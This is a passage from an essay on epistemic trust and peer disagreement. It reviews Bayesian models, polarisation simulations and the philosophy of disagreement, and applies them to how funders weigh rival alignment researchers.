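An evaluator who updates correctly will also regain trust in a thinker as others independently agree with him. After one thinker denies H, his reliability stands at 0.34. If a second, unconnected thinker also denies H, the first thinker's reliability should rise to 0.44, and after a third it should be 0.53, higher than before he spoke. By then the evaluator's credence in H is only 0.24, so the first thinker's answer no longer looks like a mistake. An evaluator who judges him unreliable after the first conversation and never revises that judgment will miss this.

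In practice, an evaluator's starting belief may be slightly biased for reasons unrelated to the thinkers she is judging. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, model people who learn how accurate their sources are by comparing the sources' reports with their own reasoning. In their model, small biases in that reasoning can produce large differences in whom people trust, and can make them overconfident in their own reasoning. People who see diverse sources can disagree about as much as people who see only sources from their own side. Telling an evaluator to read more widely may therefore do little good if she still grades what she reads by her own opinion.

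Real evaluators can also stop looking for evidence. In *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions*, Coffman, Kostyshak and Saygin (2025) had people judge whether job candidates had passed a performance threshold. Evaluators could buy up to five more pieces of evidence for five cents each. In nearly a quarter of cases they bought none, and those evaluators had more biased first impressions. They misjudged 25% of candidates when they could choose how much evidence to see, and 16% when they had to look at all five pieces. The bias came from comparisons between men and women, so the experiment is only indirectly relevant to disagreement about research.

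### Does trusting by agreement make anyone more accurate?

Judging a source's reliability by whether its reports agree with your beliefs may not be worth the trouble, even when done carefully. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) compared the two best-known Bayesian models of this process in *Formal models of source reliability*. In the first, by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source either always reports the truth or answers at random. In the second, by Erik Olsson, a source can be anything from perfectly accurate to a consistent liar, and the listener assigns a probability to each possibility. In both models, the listener trusts a source more after a report that fits her belief and less after one that doesn't.

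Merdes and colleagues simulated a listener that received ten reports from one source about one claim, and revised both its belief in the claim and its trust in the source after each report. They varied the source's true accuracy from 0 to 100% and ran each combination of settings 1,000 times. For comparison, a second listener assumed throughout that the source was right two-thirds of the time.

The listeners who revised their trust ended up hardly more accurate than the one who didn't. None of them detected a consistent liar if they had started with no opinion on the claim and mild trust in the source. Telling the listeners in advance how often claims of this kind were true improved their estimates of the source, but improved their beliefs much less. When such claims were nearly always true or nearly always false, the listeners relied on that knowledge and virtually ignored the reports.

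The listener has only her own belief to check the source against, and after the first report that belief already depends partly on the source. To get the correct answer, she must go back to her starting trust and evaluate all the reports together. But then her revised trust plays no part in what she concludes about the claim, and her starting trust influences the result however many reports she hears. She needs some other basis for that starting trust, which is why Merdes and colleagues contrast these models with outcome-based estimates, which compare past predictions with what happened. The philosopher Adam Elga objects to a related kind of bootstrapping, in which people conclude that they are more reliable than others just from their disagreements with them.

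### Whole fields that trust by agreement

The consequences are worse in a community, because people who distrust one another stop learning from one another's experiments. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017) modelled this in *Scientific Polarization*, with the dispute over chronic Lyme disease in mind. Doctors disagree about whether the infection persists after a short course of antibiotics and whether long courses help. Both sides want to help patients and can read the same articles, but each discounts the other's evidence.

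In the model, scientists choose repeatedly between two treatments. They know that treatment A succeeds half the time and that treatment B is either slightly better or slightly worse. B is in fact better. Each scientist starts with a random credence that B is better. In each round, scientists with a credence above 0.5 try B a fixed number of times, the others use A, and everyone sees all the results. Using A provides no new information, so the sceptics depend on the believers for evidence.

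Without distrust, these communities always reach a consensus, usually the right one. O'Connor and Weatherall then let each scientist doubt a colleague's results according to how far apart their credences are. If d is that distance, m is how quickly trust falls with it, and p is how likely she thought those results were beforehand, her credence that the results are real is:

credence in the results = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − p)

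When two scientists agree exactly, d is 0 and the one hearing the report accepts the results completely. When d × m reaches 1, the formula gives p, so hearing the report changes nothing. In between, she averages the belief she would hold if the results were real and the belief she would hold if they weren't, weighting each by how likely she thinks that case is.

In one of their examples, a scientist whose credence that B is better than A is 0.6 tries B ten times and succeeds seven times, which raises her credence to 0.88. A colleague whose credence is 0.3 partly discounts her results and moves only to 0.45, so he stays with A. If he had taken the results at face value, he would have reached about 0.68 and started testing B himself. The gap between them grows from 0.30 to 0.43, so he will trust her next experiment even less.

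O'Connor and Weatherall ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with 2 to 20 scientists. Across all settings, 40% of runs ended in agreement on the better treatment, 10% in agreement on the worse one, and 50% in permanent division. They warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because the figures depend on which settings are included. The pattern across settings is more informative: the faster trust fell with distance between beliefs, the more often communities split and the more scientists ended up with the false belief. When trust fell too slowly to cause a permanent split, consensus still took two or three times as long as without distrust.

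All the scientists in this model are honest and equally competent, so distrusting them can only do harm. O'Connor and Weatherall point this out and discuss another model, by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, in which one member of the community always produces skewed results. The honest scientists in that model do better if they can learn to discount evidence that looks improbable to them. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest a different rule: be wary of sources whose evidence persistently differs from most other people's. That rule would help against a lone propagandist, but in a small field with a shared mistake it would also count against the person who had noticed the mistake.

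As in the model, alignment researchers who doubt an approach seldom spend years testing it. But it is harder for them than for the simulated scientists to see what works, so they have less to bring them back together once they are divided. On the other hand, real researchers also exchange arguments, which can sometimes persuade a sceptic whom the data alone would not.

Communities can also split for reasons other than distrust. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, simulated networks of 30, 60 and 90 people who all began undecided about a claim. Everyone received occasional evidence from the world, and people who became confident told their neighbours what they believed. Some adjusted their trust in others based on whether they agreed, while others kept their trust fixed. Each person also had a "shadow" who received the same evidence but never communicated.

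Hahn and colleagues counted a network as polarised if at least one person ended with a credence above 0.999 and another below 0.001. This never happened among shadows with fixed trust. Trusting by agreement caused some polarisation by itself, communication caused more, and the two together could cause more than the sum of their separate effects. Polarisation also increased with network size. Average accuracy hardly depended on whether people adjusted their trust. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019), an earlier paper from the same group, presents people who both communicate and adjust their trust somewhat more favourably, but describes the interpretation as much less clear than the findings.

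### When the people who agree share their sources

In Hahn and colleagues' networks, people treat every neighbour's opinion as independent, even though the neighbours talk to one another. Evaluators make the same mistake when they count supporters. In the earlier example, five independent thinkers who all affirm H should raise a credence of 0.8 to 0.996. If four of them are only repeating the first, the credence should rise to 0.90, the same as for one thinker. Partial dependence gives a figure in between. With two thinkers and a 50% chance that the second copied the first, the credence should be about 0.92, compared with 0.96 if they were independent.

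Alignment researchers rarely copy opinions without thinking, but two of them may have read the same essays, worked with the same mentor and then reasoned carefully from the same assumption. Their agreement is some evidence that the reasoning is sound, but very little evidence that the assumption is true. The evaluator may be part of the same group. If her own 0.8 comes mainly from an essay the thinker also relies on, she learns almost nothing new about H from his agreement.

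When a thinker belongs to a camp, his agreement with an evaluator can lower her trust in him instead of raising it. Suppose the camp's reliable members are still right 90% of the time, but its less reliable members affirm H 90% of the time whether or not it is true. If he affirms H, the evaluator's credence in H should rise from 0.80 to only 0.88. Her trust in him should fall slightly, from 0.50 to 0.45, because unreliable members are more likely than reliable ones to affirm H. If he denies H, her credence in it should fall to 0.44 and her trust in him should rise to 0.72.

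Eidels (2023), in *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results*, asks whether a result that supports the researchers' own theory should carry the same weight as one that refutes it. It shouldn't if researchers tend to favour their own theory, so a funder should pay particular attention when a team reports that its favourite method failed. But a contrary result deserves no extra weight if it comes from someone who enjoys contradicting colleagues.

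### Applying this to a review

Before reading a proposal, the evaluator should write down her credence in its main claim and the source of that credence. A credence of 0.8 based mainly on two experiments on current models is a reason to look harder at a proposal that assumes the opposite. The same credence is a much weaker reason if she holds it because most people she respects do, especially if some of them also recommended the applicant. If she can't say where her belief came from, she can judge the applicant's reliability as if her credence were 0.5, so that neither agreement nor disagreement affects it. She loses little this way, since even a well-founded 0.8 would have moved her trust only to 0.60 after agreement or 0.34 after disagreement.

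When an applicant disagrees with her, she should weigh his claim using the trust she had in him before he made it. If the disagreement lowers her trust, she can use the lower figure later, on a different question. If he makes another claim about the same question, she should go back to her original figures and consider both claims together. Otherwise she will overrate a supporter who repeats himself. For example, if her confidence in H starts at 0.8, two statements in favour of H from the same person should raise it to 0.94, even if his errors on the two occasions are independent. If she carried her raised trust forward from the first statement to the second, she would reach 0.96.

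A reader weighing referees' agreement should ask supporters what persuaded them. If five referees all cite the same result, she has five readings of one result, and checking that result will probably teach her more than finding a sixth referee. She should ask critics too, since they may all have got their objection from one influential post.

Keeping method scores separate from belief in the conclusion also prevents double-counting. Suppose five reviewers each have a credence of 0.8 in H and lower their method scores because a study contradicts it. A fund manager with the same credence reads the low scores and discounts the study again because she finds its conclusion implausible. The same belief has counted against the study six times, and the manager can't undo this because she sees only the final scores. With separate scores, a reviewer of the cheating experiment can report that the tasks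 were fresh and the comparison was fair, and add that she still doubts the method would work on a more capable model.

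## How far to move when a capable thinker disagrees

So far, the evaluator has treated her own credence of 0.8 as a fixed starting point. Suppose a colleague she considers as capable as herself studies the same experiments and arrives at 0.2. One of them has probably misjudged the evidence. Her reasoning still looks right to her, but she can't conclude from this that he made the mistake, because his reasoning looks right to him too.

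Philosophers use the term "epistemic peer" for someone you think is as likely as you to be right when the two of you disagree. Conciliationists hold that a peer's disagreement should move you substantially towards the peer's opinion. Defenders of steadfastness hold that you may sometimes keep your opinion, or most of it. The two sides argue mainly about cases like horse races and restaurant bills, where it is easy to say who is a peer, but in research this is often the hardest part of the problem.

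### The equal weight view

Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) presents the best-known conciliatory view. In his example, you and a friend watch a horse race, and you have no reason to think either of you is the better judge. You become confident that Horse A won, and she becomes equally confident that Horse B won. Elga concludes that you should think you are no more likely to be right than she is.

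His general rule also covers advisers who are better or worse judges than you. When an adviser disagrees, your probability that you are right should equal the probability you would have given it before thinking the issue through and hearing the adviser's answer, conditional on what you have since learned about the circumstances:

P(I am right, now) = P(I am right, with the disputed reasoning set aside | we disagree in these circumstances)

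"Before" can mean setting aside your reasoning about the disputed issue, even if you made up your mind years before meeting the adviser. You then ask which of you would seem more likely to be right.

The circumstances of a disagreement can make a large difference to how far you should move. If you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and before any dispute you would have been 80% confident that she'd be the one mistaken if you disagreed on a hot day, you should be 80% confident that she's mistaken when that happens. But you can't count your detailed reasoning about the disputed question among the circumstances, because you would then be using your own answer to decide who answered correctly.

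The restaurant bill tests this restriction. You and a friend split the bill for a modest dinner, and you get $28 each while she gets $280. Giving both answers equal weight would be silly. Elga replies that the circumstances of the disagreement include how absurd her answer seems to you, and that before doing the sum you would have expected to be right in a dispute where her answer seemed that absurd. But if she finds your answer just as absurd, and each of you has had to concede about half the time in past disputes of this kind, you should go back to giving both answers equal weight.

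A reviewer who finds a proposal absurd can count that reaction in her own favour only if such reactions have usually proved right. People splitting a bill quickly find out whether a figure that seemed absurd was wrong, but an alignment reviewer may have dismissed dozens of proposals as absurd without ever learning whether she was right.

### The bootstrapping argument

Elga's main argument for equal weight is a reduction to absurdity:

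1. At the start, you think that you and your friend are equally likely to be mistaken when you disagree.
2. Suppose that in each dispute you may nevertheless be 70% confident that she is the one who is mistaken.
3. After many disputes, you should then be extremely confident that you have been right more often than she has. With 100 independent disputes, your confidence would exceed 99.99%.
4. You should therefore be extremely confident that you are the better judge.
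5. But nobody has told you who won a single race, and comparing your answers with hers can't show whose were correct.
6. So you may not favour yourself in each dispute, whether by 70% or by any other figure above 50%.

Comparing your answers with another judge's gives you no evidence that you are the better judge, even if you judged nearly every race correctly. Elga compares this to checking your colour vision by looking at red walls and noting each time that you saw the colour correctly, which is worthless even if your eyes are perfect.

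If a reviewer lists the papers on which a rival camp disagreed with her and concludes from the list that its members have poor judgement, she is assuming that her own verdicts were right. To assess their judgement, she needs to know who turned out to be right about some of those papers.

### Does it matter who judged the evidence correctly?

On the right-reasons view, if the original evidence supports your conclusion, you may keep it when a peer disagrees, and your peer should switch. Thomas Kelly defended a position of this kind in 2005 but moves away from it in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*. He imagines a mathematician who proves a conjecture and shows the proof to one colleague after another, each of whom independently declares it unsound. Although the proof is correct, it would be unreasonable for her to stay practically certain of it, because she knows that she can make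 mistakes and has just received evidence that she made one.

Kelly thinks the equal weight view, on which peers who disagree should split the difference, gives too little weight to the evidence they started with. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2 in some claim, and one peer arrives at 0.2 and the other at 0.8. Splitting the difference puts both at 0.5, and Kelly finds it implausible that they should move equally far when only one of them made a mistake. In another of his cases, the evidence supports 0.3, but the peers arrive at 0.7 and 0.9 and settle on 0.8. If averaging made 0.8 reasonable, two people could make a baseless opinion rational just by telling each other what they think.

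He proposes the total evidence view instead. What you should believe depends on both the original evidence and how you and your peers responded to it. When two peers disagree, the one who judged correctly should move towards the other, but usually less than halfway. As more people reach their opinions independently, those opinions matter more relative to the original evidence.

Kelly also answers the bootstrapping argument by rejecting its second step, because he thinks no fixed percentage applies to every dispute. Whether you should think you or your friend is mistaken varies from one dispute to the next. He also thinks you can reasonably stop counting someone as a peer because of how she argues. In his example, a member of a seminar seems sensible at the first meeting but spends the rest of the term defending her views with flimsy arguments and weak replies to objections. You can conclude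 that she isn't your peer after all, provided her arguments really are flimsy and don't just seem so because you are dogmatic.

Kelly's view is plausible as an account of what people ought to believe, but it is hard to follow in practice. He accepts that being a dogmatic listener may feel exactly like being a perceptive one. If both peers try to follow his view, the one who misread the evidence will also think it supports him, so he too will stay close to his original opinion.

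A fund that sets a rule for all its reviewers doesn't know in advance which of them will be right. In Kelly's example, suppose the claim has a 20% chance of being true, and each credence is scored by its expected squared distance from the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). The expected error is 0.16 for a credence of 0.2, 0.52 for 0.8, and 0.25 for 0.5. If the reviewers keep their credences of 0.2 and 0.8, their average error is 0.34, and if both move to 0.5, it is 0.25. The reviewer who was right does worse, but the other improves by three times as much. This is a reason to have reviewers move to the midpoint when the fund can't tell which of them is right, but not when a further check could show who misread the evidence.

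Kelly also objects that the equal weight view seems to assume that any body of evidence supports exactly one credence, which he doubts. If two peers hold different credences and know that both are reasonable, he sees no reason for either to move. Reviewers A and B in the anti-cheating example were in roughly this position, since each reasoned correctly from a different starting point. But Elga's rule concerns who is likely to be right, and a reviewer can reason correctly from a bad starting point. A funder who wants to know whether a method will work therefore has a reason to listen to both reviewers.

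### Setting your own reasoning aside

David Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, traces the dispute to a principle he calls Independence. Under this principle, when you assess someone's opinion to decide how far to change your own, you shouldn't rely on the reasoning that led you to your opinion. Otherwise you could say, "She disagrees with me about this claim, but the claim is true, so she is wrong and I can ignore her," and a layman could dismiss every expert in a field the same way.

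In reply to Kelly, Christensen points out that conciliationism only covers how to respond to one piece of evidence, the peer's disagreement. Someone who misreads the data and then responds properly to a peer may still hold an unreasonable belief, because he never corrected the original mistake. Kelly's two peers who settle on 0.8 are in this position.

Independence seems too strict when you have excellent grounds for your answer. Suppose you work out each person's share of a bill on paper, check it several times with a calculator, and get $43 every time. Your friend, who seems to have been just as careful, gets $45. Most people think you should stay fairly confident in $43. Christensen agrees, but says you can justify this without appealing to the sum itself. Two people using such reliable methods almost never disagree, so something odd must have happened. You know that you aren't joking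 or drunk and that you paid attention, but you can't be as sure of this about your friend. If you had each done the sum once in your head, an ordinary slip would be the most likely explanation, and either of you could have made it.

He treats Kelly's seminar similarly, using an analogy to almanacs. Suppose 99% of almanacs are right about 98% of facts, and the other 1% are right about only 1% of facts. You have good reason to be sure that yours is one of the reliable ones. If a stranger's almanac contradicts yours on one true-or-false question, your confidence in your answer should fall from 0.98 to about 0.60, and the chance that the stranger has a bad almanac rises from 1% to 20%. If the almanacs also contradict each other on two more unrelated questions, that chance exceeds 99%, and you can trust your first answer again.

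Repeated disagreement can thus justify distrusting the other person's almanac without bootstrapping, but only if you already had a separate reason to trust your own. Without one, repeated contradictions show only that somebody's almanac is bad, and it could be yours. The questions must also be unrelated, and those that divide alignment researchers rarely are.

Lord (2013), in *From Independence to Conciliationism*, argues that the principle is false. In his example, letters keep arriving at your home for a former tenant, Adams, so Priscilla, who sorts the mail, reasonably believes that Adams still lives there. You know who lives in your own home, and Lord finds it absurd that the principle would bar you from citing this as a reason to discount her opinion. He also rejects a version restricted to people with the same evidence, because a professor who disagrees with a student about what a passage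 says should still be able to point to the sentence that settles it. He thinks the last version, which applies only to peers, is probably false too.

Lord's examples weaken the general principle more than the practical advice. If an evaluator knows about a failed replication and the applicant doesn't, she can discount his confidence. She should also tell him about it, because his answer may show that she has misunderstood the replication. If they still disagree once both know about it, Lord's mail example no longer gives her a reason to discount his confidence.

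### When the disagreement is about disagreement

Philosophers disagree about conciliationism, so a conciliationist who follows her own advice should apparently lose confidence in the view. Elga himself presses this objection in a chapter of Feldman and Warfield's collection *Disagreement* (2010). He imagines that the magazine *Consumer Reports* recommends toaster X but also tells readers to follow a rival magazine, which recommends toaster Y, so nobody can follow both pieces of advice. A method for forming beliefs has the same fault if it sometimes recommends a competing method, so Elga rejects the view that you should conciliate about everything.

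Elga supports conciliation on other subjects but exempts disagreements about how to respond to disagreement. He argues that this exemption is not arbitrary, because any fundamental method has to be dogmatic about its own correctness to give consistent advice.

In *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, Christensen (2013) imagines Connie, who is 99% confident of conciliationism and meets Steadman, a peer who is just as confident of the steadfast view. She drops to about 50%. But now she thinks there is an even chance that she should have stayed at 99%, so she averages what the two views recommend and goes up to about 75%. Since conciliationism now seems more likely, she gives its recommendation more weight and drops to about 62%, and so on. Her confidence settles at about two-thirds, but Christensen finds the reasoning odd, because the more Connie believes in conciliationism, the more this method lowers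 her confidence in it.

Dixon (2024) argues in *No hope for conciliationism* that the view defeats itself, while *More hope for conciliationism* defends the view. Gausselin, in *Conciliationism and the Peer-Undermining Problem*, develops a related objection meant to survive most existing replies. These objections don't show that steadfast philosophers are right, since Weintraub (2023) finds in *Who's Afraid of Disagreement about Disagreement?* that many views of disagreement are vulnerable to the problem to some extent. Christensen told 3:16 AM, an interview site, that he is less confident in conciliationism than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists accepted it, but probably a bit more confident than the view allows.

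A funder can tolerate this problem because she can apply a rule to disputes about grant proposals without applying it to disputes about the rule itself. Deciding whom to count as a peer is a more serious problem for her.

### Ann and Beth

The equal weight view seems to require people to give up nearly all their controversial opinions, since thoughtful people disagree about politics, ethics and philosophy. Elga denies that it does, and his explanation is the most important part of his paper for evaluators.

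Ann and Beth are friends from opposite ends of the political spectrum, and they disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. If they disagreed about 5,243,324 × 922, Ann could set her own calculation aside and judge Beth by her training and past results in arithmetic. But when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she still has opinions on whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics. She has discussed these questions with Beth and thinks Beth got most of them wrong. So Ann expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too, and doesn't count her as a peer on that question, however clever and honest Beth is.

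So the equal weight view doesn't require Ann to move her view halfway towards Beth's. If Ann thinks Beth has been wrong often enough about related matters, Beth's disagreement should make her more confident. Elga accepts that, in practice, his rule means deferring most to people whose views on closely linked matters resemble your own.

One objection is that Ann isn't entitled to assume she is right about the linked questions, so she should treat them all as one large dispute and set aside her reasoning about all of them. Elga replies that there would then be no fact about what Ann thinks of Beth's judgement. Ann would still know whether Beth is good at mathematics or film criticism, but she would have set aside her opinion on whether such abilities help people reason well about ethics. He compares this to asking what you would think of the actress Jennifer Lopez if you set aside your belief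 that the Earth exists. Where the disagreement covers only abortion and a few related issues, he agrees that Ann should give Beth's opinion significant weight.

Christensen doubts that Ann would have no evidence left for judging Beth, because she would still know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments. He proposes that you should move towards another person's view to the extent that you have strong reasons, independent of the dispute, to think her equally well informed and equally likely to have reasoned correctly. On this view, you should move gradually less as the dispute widens, and hardly at all towards a stranger in a tinfoil hat who rejects nearly everything you believe.

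Kelly finds a tension between this part of Elga's paper and the ban on bootstrapping. Suppose Ann learns about all her disagreements with Beth first, and only later about the many moral questions on which they agree. She never counts Beth as a peer, so she keeps her own opinions. If she learns about the agreements first, she counts Beth as a peer and can't use the later disagreements to demote her. Ann ends up with the same information in both cases, but must suspend judgement only in the second. The order in which she hears Beth's opinions shouldn't matter that much.

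### The same problem in alignment

Clara and Dev are imaginary alignment researchers. Clara thinks current models are similar enough to future ones that we can learn a lot from experiments on current models, and she counts a measured fall in cheating as progress. Dev expects much more capable models to differ in the ways that matter. He counts a result as progress only if it explains why a method would keep working on those models. They disagree about whether a new anti-cheating method would work on a much more capable model.

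Clara follows Elga's rule and sets aside her reasoning about this method, but she still remembers that Dev dismissed three earlier methods she thought promising and praised theoretical work she considers irrelevant. She therefore expects to be right if they disagree, so his doubts hardly move her. Dev treats her enthusiasm the same way. But when Eva, who agrees with Clara about nearly everything else, also doubts the method, Clara counts her as a peer and lowers her confidence in it to about 50%. The rule therefore lets Clara favour people who agree with her when she decides who her peers are, even though it seemed to forbid such favouritism.

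The earlier example, in which half of all thinkers are right 90% of the time and the rest 50%, shows how strong this effect can be. Clara has a credence of 0.8 in her answers to five background questions. Eva agrees with her on all five, and Dev disagrees on all five. The table shows how often Clara should expect each of them to be right about new questions.

| How the five questions are related | Expected accuracy of Eva | Expected accuracy of Dev |
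|---|---|---|
| Independent of one another | 85% | 51% |
| One question in five forms | 74% | 64% |

If the questions are independent, Clara can almost ignore Dev. But if all her answers follow from the assumption that current models resemble future ones, she and Dev have only one disagreement, and she has counted it five times. Elga's explanation depends on the disputed questions being linked, but the more closely they are linked, the less evidence disagreement over them provides about anyone's judgement.

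The result could reflect the evidence or a defect in the rule, depending on where Clara's background opinions came from. If she and Dev had both predicted how earlier methods would perform on new models, and only her predictions had come true, his record would be a good reason to trust him less, and the rule would simply take that evidence into account. If nobody has tested their background opinions, her low rating of Dev has no more support than her original assumption about future models. Elga's rule can't correct this, because it covers how to use a rating of an adviser but not how to arrive at one, a question he expressly sets aside.

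Clara and Dev also have more in common than Ann and Beth do in the extreme version of their case. They accept the same mathematics, can read the same code and would usually agree on whether an experiment had a fair comparison model. Clara can rate Dev on those matters without deciding who is right about future models. Dev's doubts should therefore get some weight under Christensen's graded principle, though probably less than they would in a dispute about one experiment. Clara can get better evidence from checks that don't assume either side's conclusion.

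### Pooling two credences

A funder asks Clara and Dev how likely the method is to work on a much more capable model. Clara says 0.9 and Dev says 0.3. The funder has no reason to trust either more than the other and needs a single figure. She can average the two credences:

(0.9 + 0.3) ÷ 2 = 0.60

Or she can take the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying the odds together and taking the square root. Clara's odds are 9 to 1 and Dev's are 3 to 7:

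√(9 × 3/7) ≈ 1.96, which is a probability of about 0.66

The plain average makes sense if the funder thinks one of them has assessed the evidence correctly and the other has made a serious mistake, but she can't tell which. Each figure, 0.9 and 0.3, then has a 50% chance of being right. The geometric mean of the odds is easier to defend if both have read roughly the same evidence competently, but each has somewhat over- or underestimated its strength. Evidence multiplies odds, so this kind of mean tends to cancel out errors about its strength.

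The geometric mean also gives the same answer whether new evidence arrives before or after pooling. If all three accept a new result with a likelihood ratio of 3, the funder reaches about 0.85 either way. With the plain average, she reaches 0.82 if she pools first, but only 0.76 if Clara and Dev update first. But the geometric mean gives a lot of influence to anyone who claims near-certainty. If Clara had said 0.999, the geometric mean would be about 0.95 and the plain average 0.65. A funder who suspects that her advisers exaggerate should prefer the plain average.

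Both methods fail if the advisers have independent evidence. If Clara and Dev had each started at 0.5 and run separate experiments, the funder should multiply their odds without taking the square root, which gives about 0.79. Christensen describes a similar problem that can arise even when two people have the same evidence. Suppose you are 0.92 confident of something after allowing for the chance that you made a mistake, and you learn that a peer independently reached 0.91. Averaging would lower your confidence slightly, but her answer is a reason to think you didn't make a mistake, so your confidence should rise.

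People who disagree should also pool their credences, not their answers. Two friends who calculate their share of a bill as $43 and $45 shouldn't settle on $44, which is less likely to be right than either figure.

### Lewis and Yudkowsky on modesty

Two works from 2017 brought this dispute to people who work on AI risk. In the essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*, Gregory Lewis argues that on most questions you should give almost no special weight to the view you find most persuasive, and should adopt roughly what an idealised consensus of experts would conclude. He starts from the symmetry between two peers and extends it to larger groups, in which your view is only one among many. He also warns against dismissing experts' opinion as biased without checking whether you have the same biases.

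Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field of AI alignment, argues against this kind of modesty in his book *Inadequate Equilibria*. He says you should ask whether the people and institutions involved had the incentives and the means to find the right answer. His main example is the Bank of Japan. He had sided with economists who said the bank was keeping money too tight, although he knew far less about monetary policy than its staff. He thought the bank's decision-makers had little to gain personally from getting the policy right. Japan's economy improved after the bank changed course. He also describes treating his partner's winter depression with far more light bulbs than a standard light box contains, after finding no sign that researchers had tried it.

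Both of Yudkowsky's examples had results he could observe. Alignment researchers can tell equally convincing stories about why a rival camp has bad incentives, but they may wait many years to find out who was right. Cranks tell such stories too. Yudkowsky recognises part of this danger and urges readers to run experiments, make bets and admit mistakes.

Lewis's advice is also hard to follow in alignment, since the field has no consensus to adopt, and Clara and Dev would choose different experts. His advice is sounder when the evaluator has no special knowledge of the dispute. A funder who finds Clara's essays more persuasive than Dev's, but can't name a mistake in Dev's, has little reason to go above the pooled figure. Yudkowsky's question becomes useful when its answer doesn't depend on who is right. For instance, if most of a method's supporters work for the company that sells it, both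 Clara and Dev can accept that as a reason for caution.

### Impressions and beliefs

Lewis distinguishes two estimates of how likely a claim is. The first, often called an impression, comes from your own reading of the evidence. The second is your belief after you have taken other people's opinions into account. For example, Clara's impression might be 0.9 and her belief 0.6. Reporting both lets her be modest without hiding what she thinks of the evidence.

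It also prevents double counting. Suppose three equally reliable reviewers have impressions of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3, which average 0.47. They speak in turn, and each averages her own impression with the reports she has already heard. The first says 0.8, the second says 0.55 and the third also says 0.55. A funder who averages these reports gets 0.63. The first reviewer's impression gets two-thirds of the weight instead of one-third, only because she spoke first. If all three had reported their original impressions, the funder could have pooled them correctly.

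Researchers can reasonably choose projects by their own impressions. Christensen remarks that research goes best when different people pursue different lines at once. If everyone worked on whatever had the highest pooled credence, promising alternatives would go untested. A researcher also tends to do better work on an approach whose logic she understands, and if she is wrong, she mostly loses her own time. The philosopher Catherine Elgin allows for this by distinguishing belief in a claim from acceptance, which is roughly a willingness to work from it. As Feldman and Warfield summarise her chapter, continuing to accept a disputed claim can be valuable enough to be rational. How a funder should divide money between rival agendas is a separate problem.

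Decisions that affect other people should usually follow beliefs that take others' disagreement into account, rather than one person's impression. Suppose a company will release a more capable model only if the chance that the anti-cheating method works is at least 85%. If Clara decides based on her impression of 90%, she will release the model. If she pools her credence with Dev's, she will not, since both methods of pooling give a figure well below 85%. When ten companies each act on their own impressions, the most optimistic one can impose the risk on everyone, even if the other nine judged the evidence correctly. Clara can still follow her impression in her own research and spend the next two years improving the method, while voting against relying on it now.

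## Assessing a thinker without assuming the disputed conclusion

Clara rated Dev by his opinions on unsettled questions, so her rating assumed the views he disputed. To judge him fairly, she needs reasons to trust or distrust him that don't depend on the disputed conclusion. If she finds that he misreported an experiment, for example, he has to accept that this counts against him, whatever he thinks about future models.

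### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a layperson could use to choose between rival experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with each, appraisals by other experts, the rivals' interests and biases, and their track records. Most of these are less useful in a field without shared standards.

A layperson usually can't tell whether an expert's technical premises are true or whether they support the conclusion, but she can see how each expert responds to objections. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, Goldman takes this as some evidence that the first knows more. He warns, though, that quick, smooth replies may only show skill at debating. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks this worry makes the test nearly useless,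 since a well-prepared debater will seem more convincing than any real expert who debates badly. An evaluator can partly avoid the problem by reading written exchanges and listing the objections each side never addressed.

Counting supporters is risky for the reason given earlier, that they may share their sources. Goldman states the condition exactly. If X already believes a claim H, then Y's agreement adds evidence only if

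P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false)

Someone who only repeats X's view fails this test, but Y can pass it by hearing X's reasons, looking for flaws he missed and finding none. It therefore helps to ask a supporter which objections she considered. Levy doubts that outsiders can judge independence well, because scientists routinely and rightly rely on one another, and it takes knowledge of the field to tell when they do so too much.

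Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because established authorities certify people who have mastered the methods and accepted the facts that those authorities consider fundamental. A fellowship with an alignment research group may therefore partly reflect agreement with that group. A doctorate in mathematics is better evidence, at least of someone's ability to write a proof, because every camp accepts mathematics.

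Evidence about a researcher's interests is fairly useful for judging them without assuming the disputed conclusion, because an evaluator can often find out who pays a researcher without understanding the research. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. But in alignment both sides may have something to gain. An AI company's employee may benefit if current methods look adequate, while a nonprofit raising money for an alternative benefits if they look inadequate.

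Goldman considers track records the best source of evidence about which experts to trust. Ordinary people can't work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day can see whether it happens and check who predicted it correctly. The most disputed claims in alignment have no date on which they can be checked. Evaluators can score a thinker's shorter-term forecasts, but there will often be few of them.

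Levy's general complaint is that people can use these criteria only to extend their existing trust to new people and claims. A person who trusts the wrong experts will ask them who else is an expert, and will find their replies to critics convincing.

### Cognitive islands

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, C. Thi Nguyen studies the fields where this danger is greatest. He calls a field a cognitive island if outsiders have no test for expertise in it and it has no links to another field with such a test. Car repair isn't an island, because anyone can see whether the car starts. The most likely examples, he suggests, are morality and aesthetics. He also describes near-islands, such as high finance before the mortgage crash, where tests existed but were so obscure that outsiders could hardly use them.

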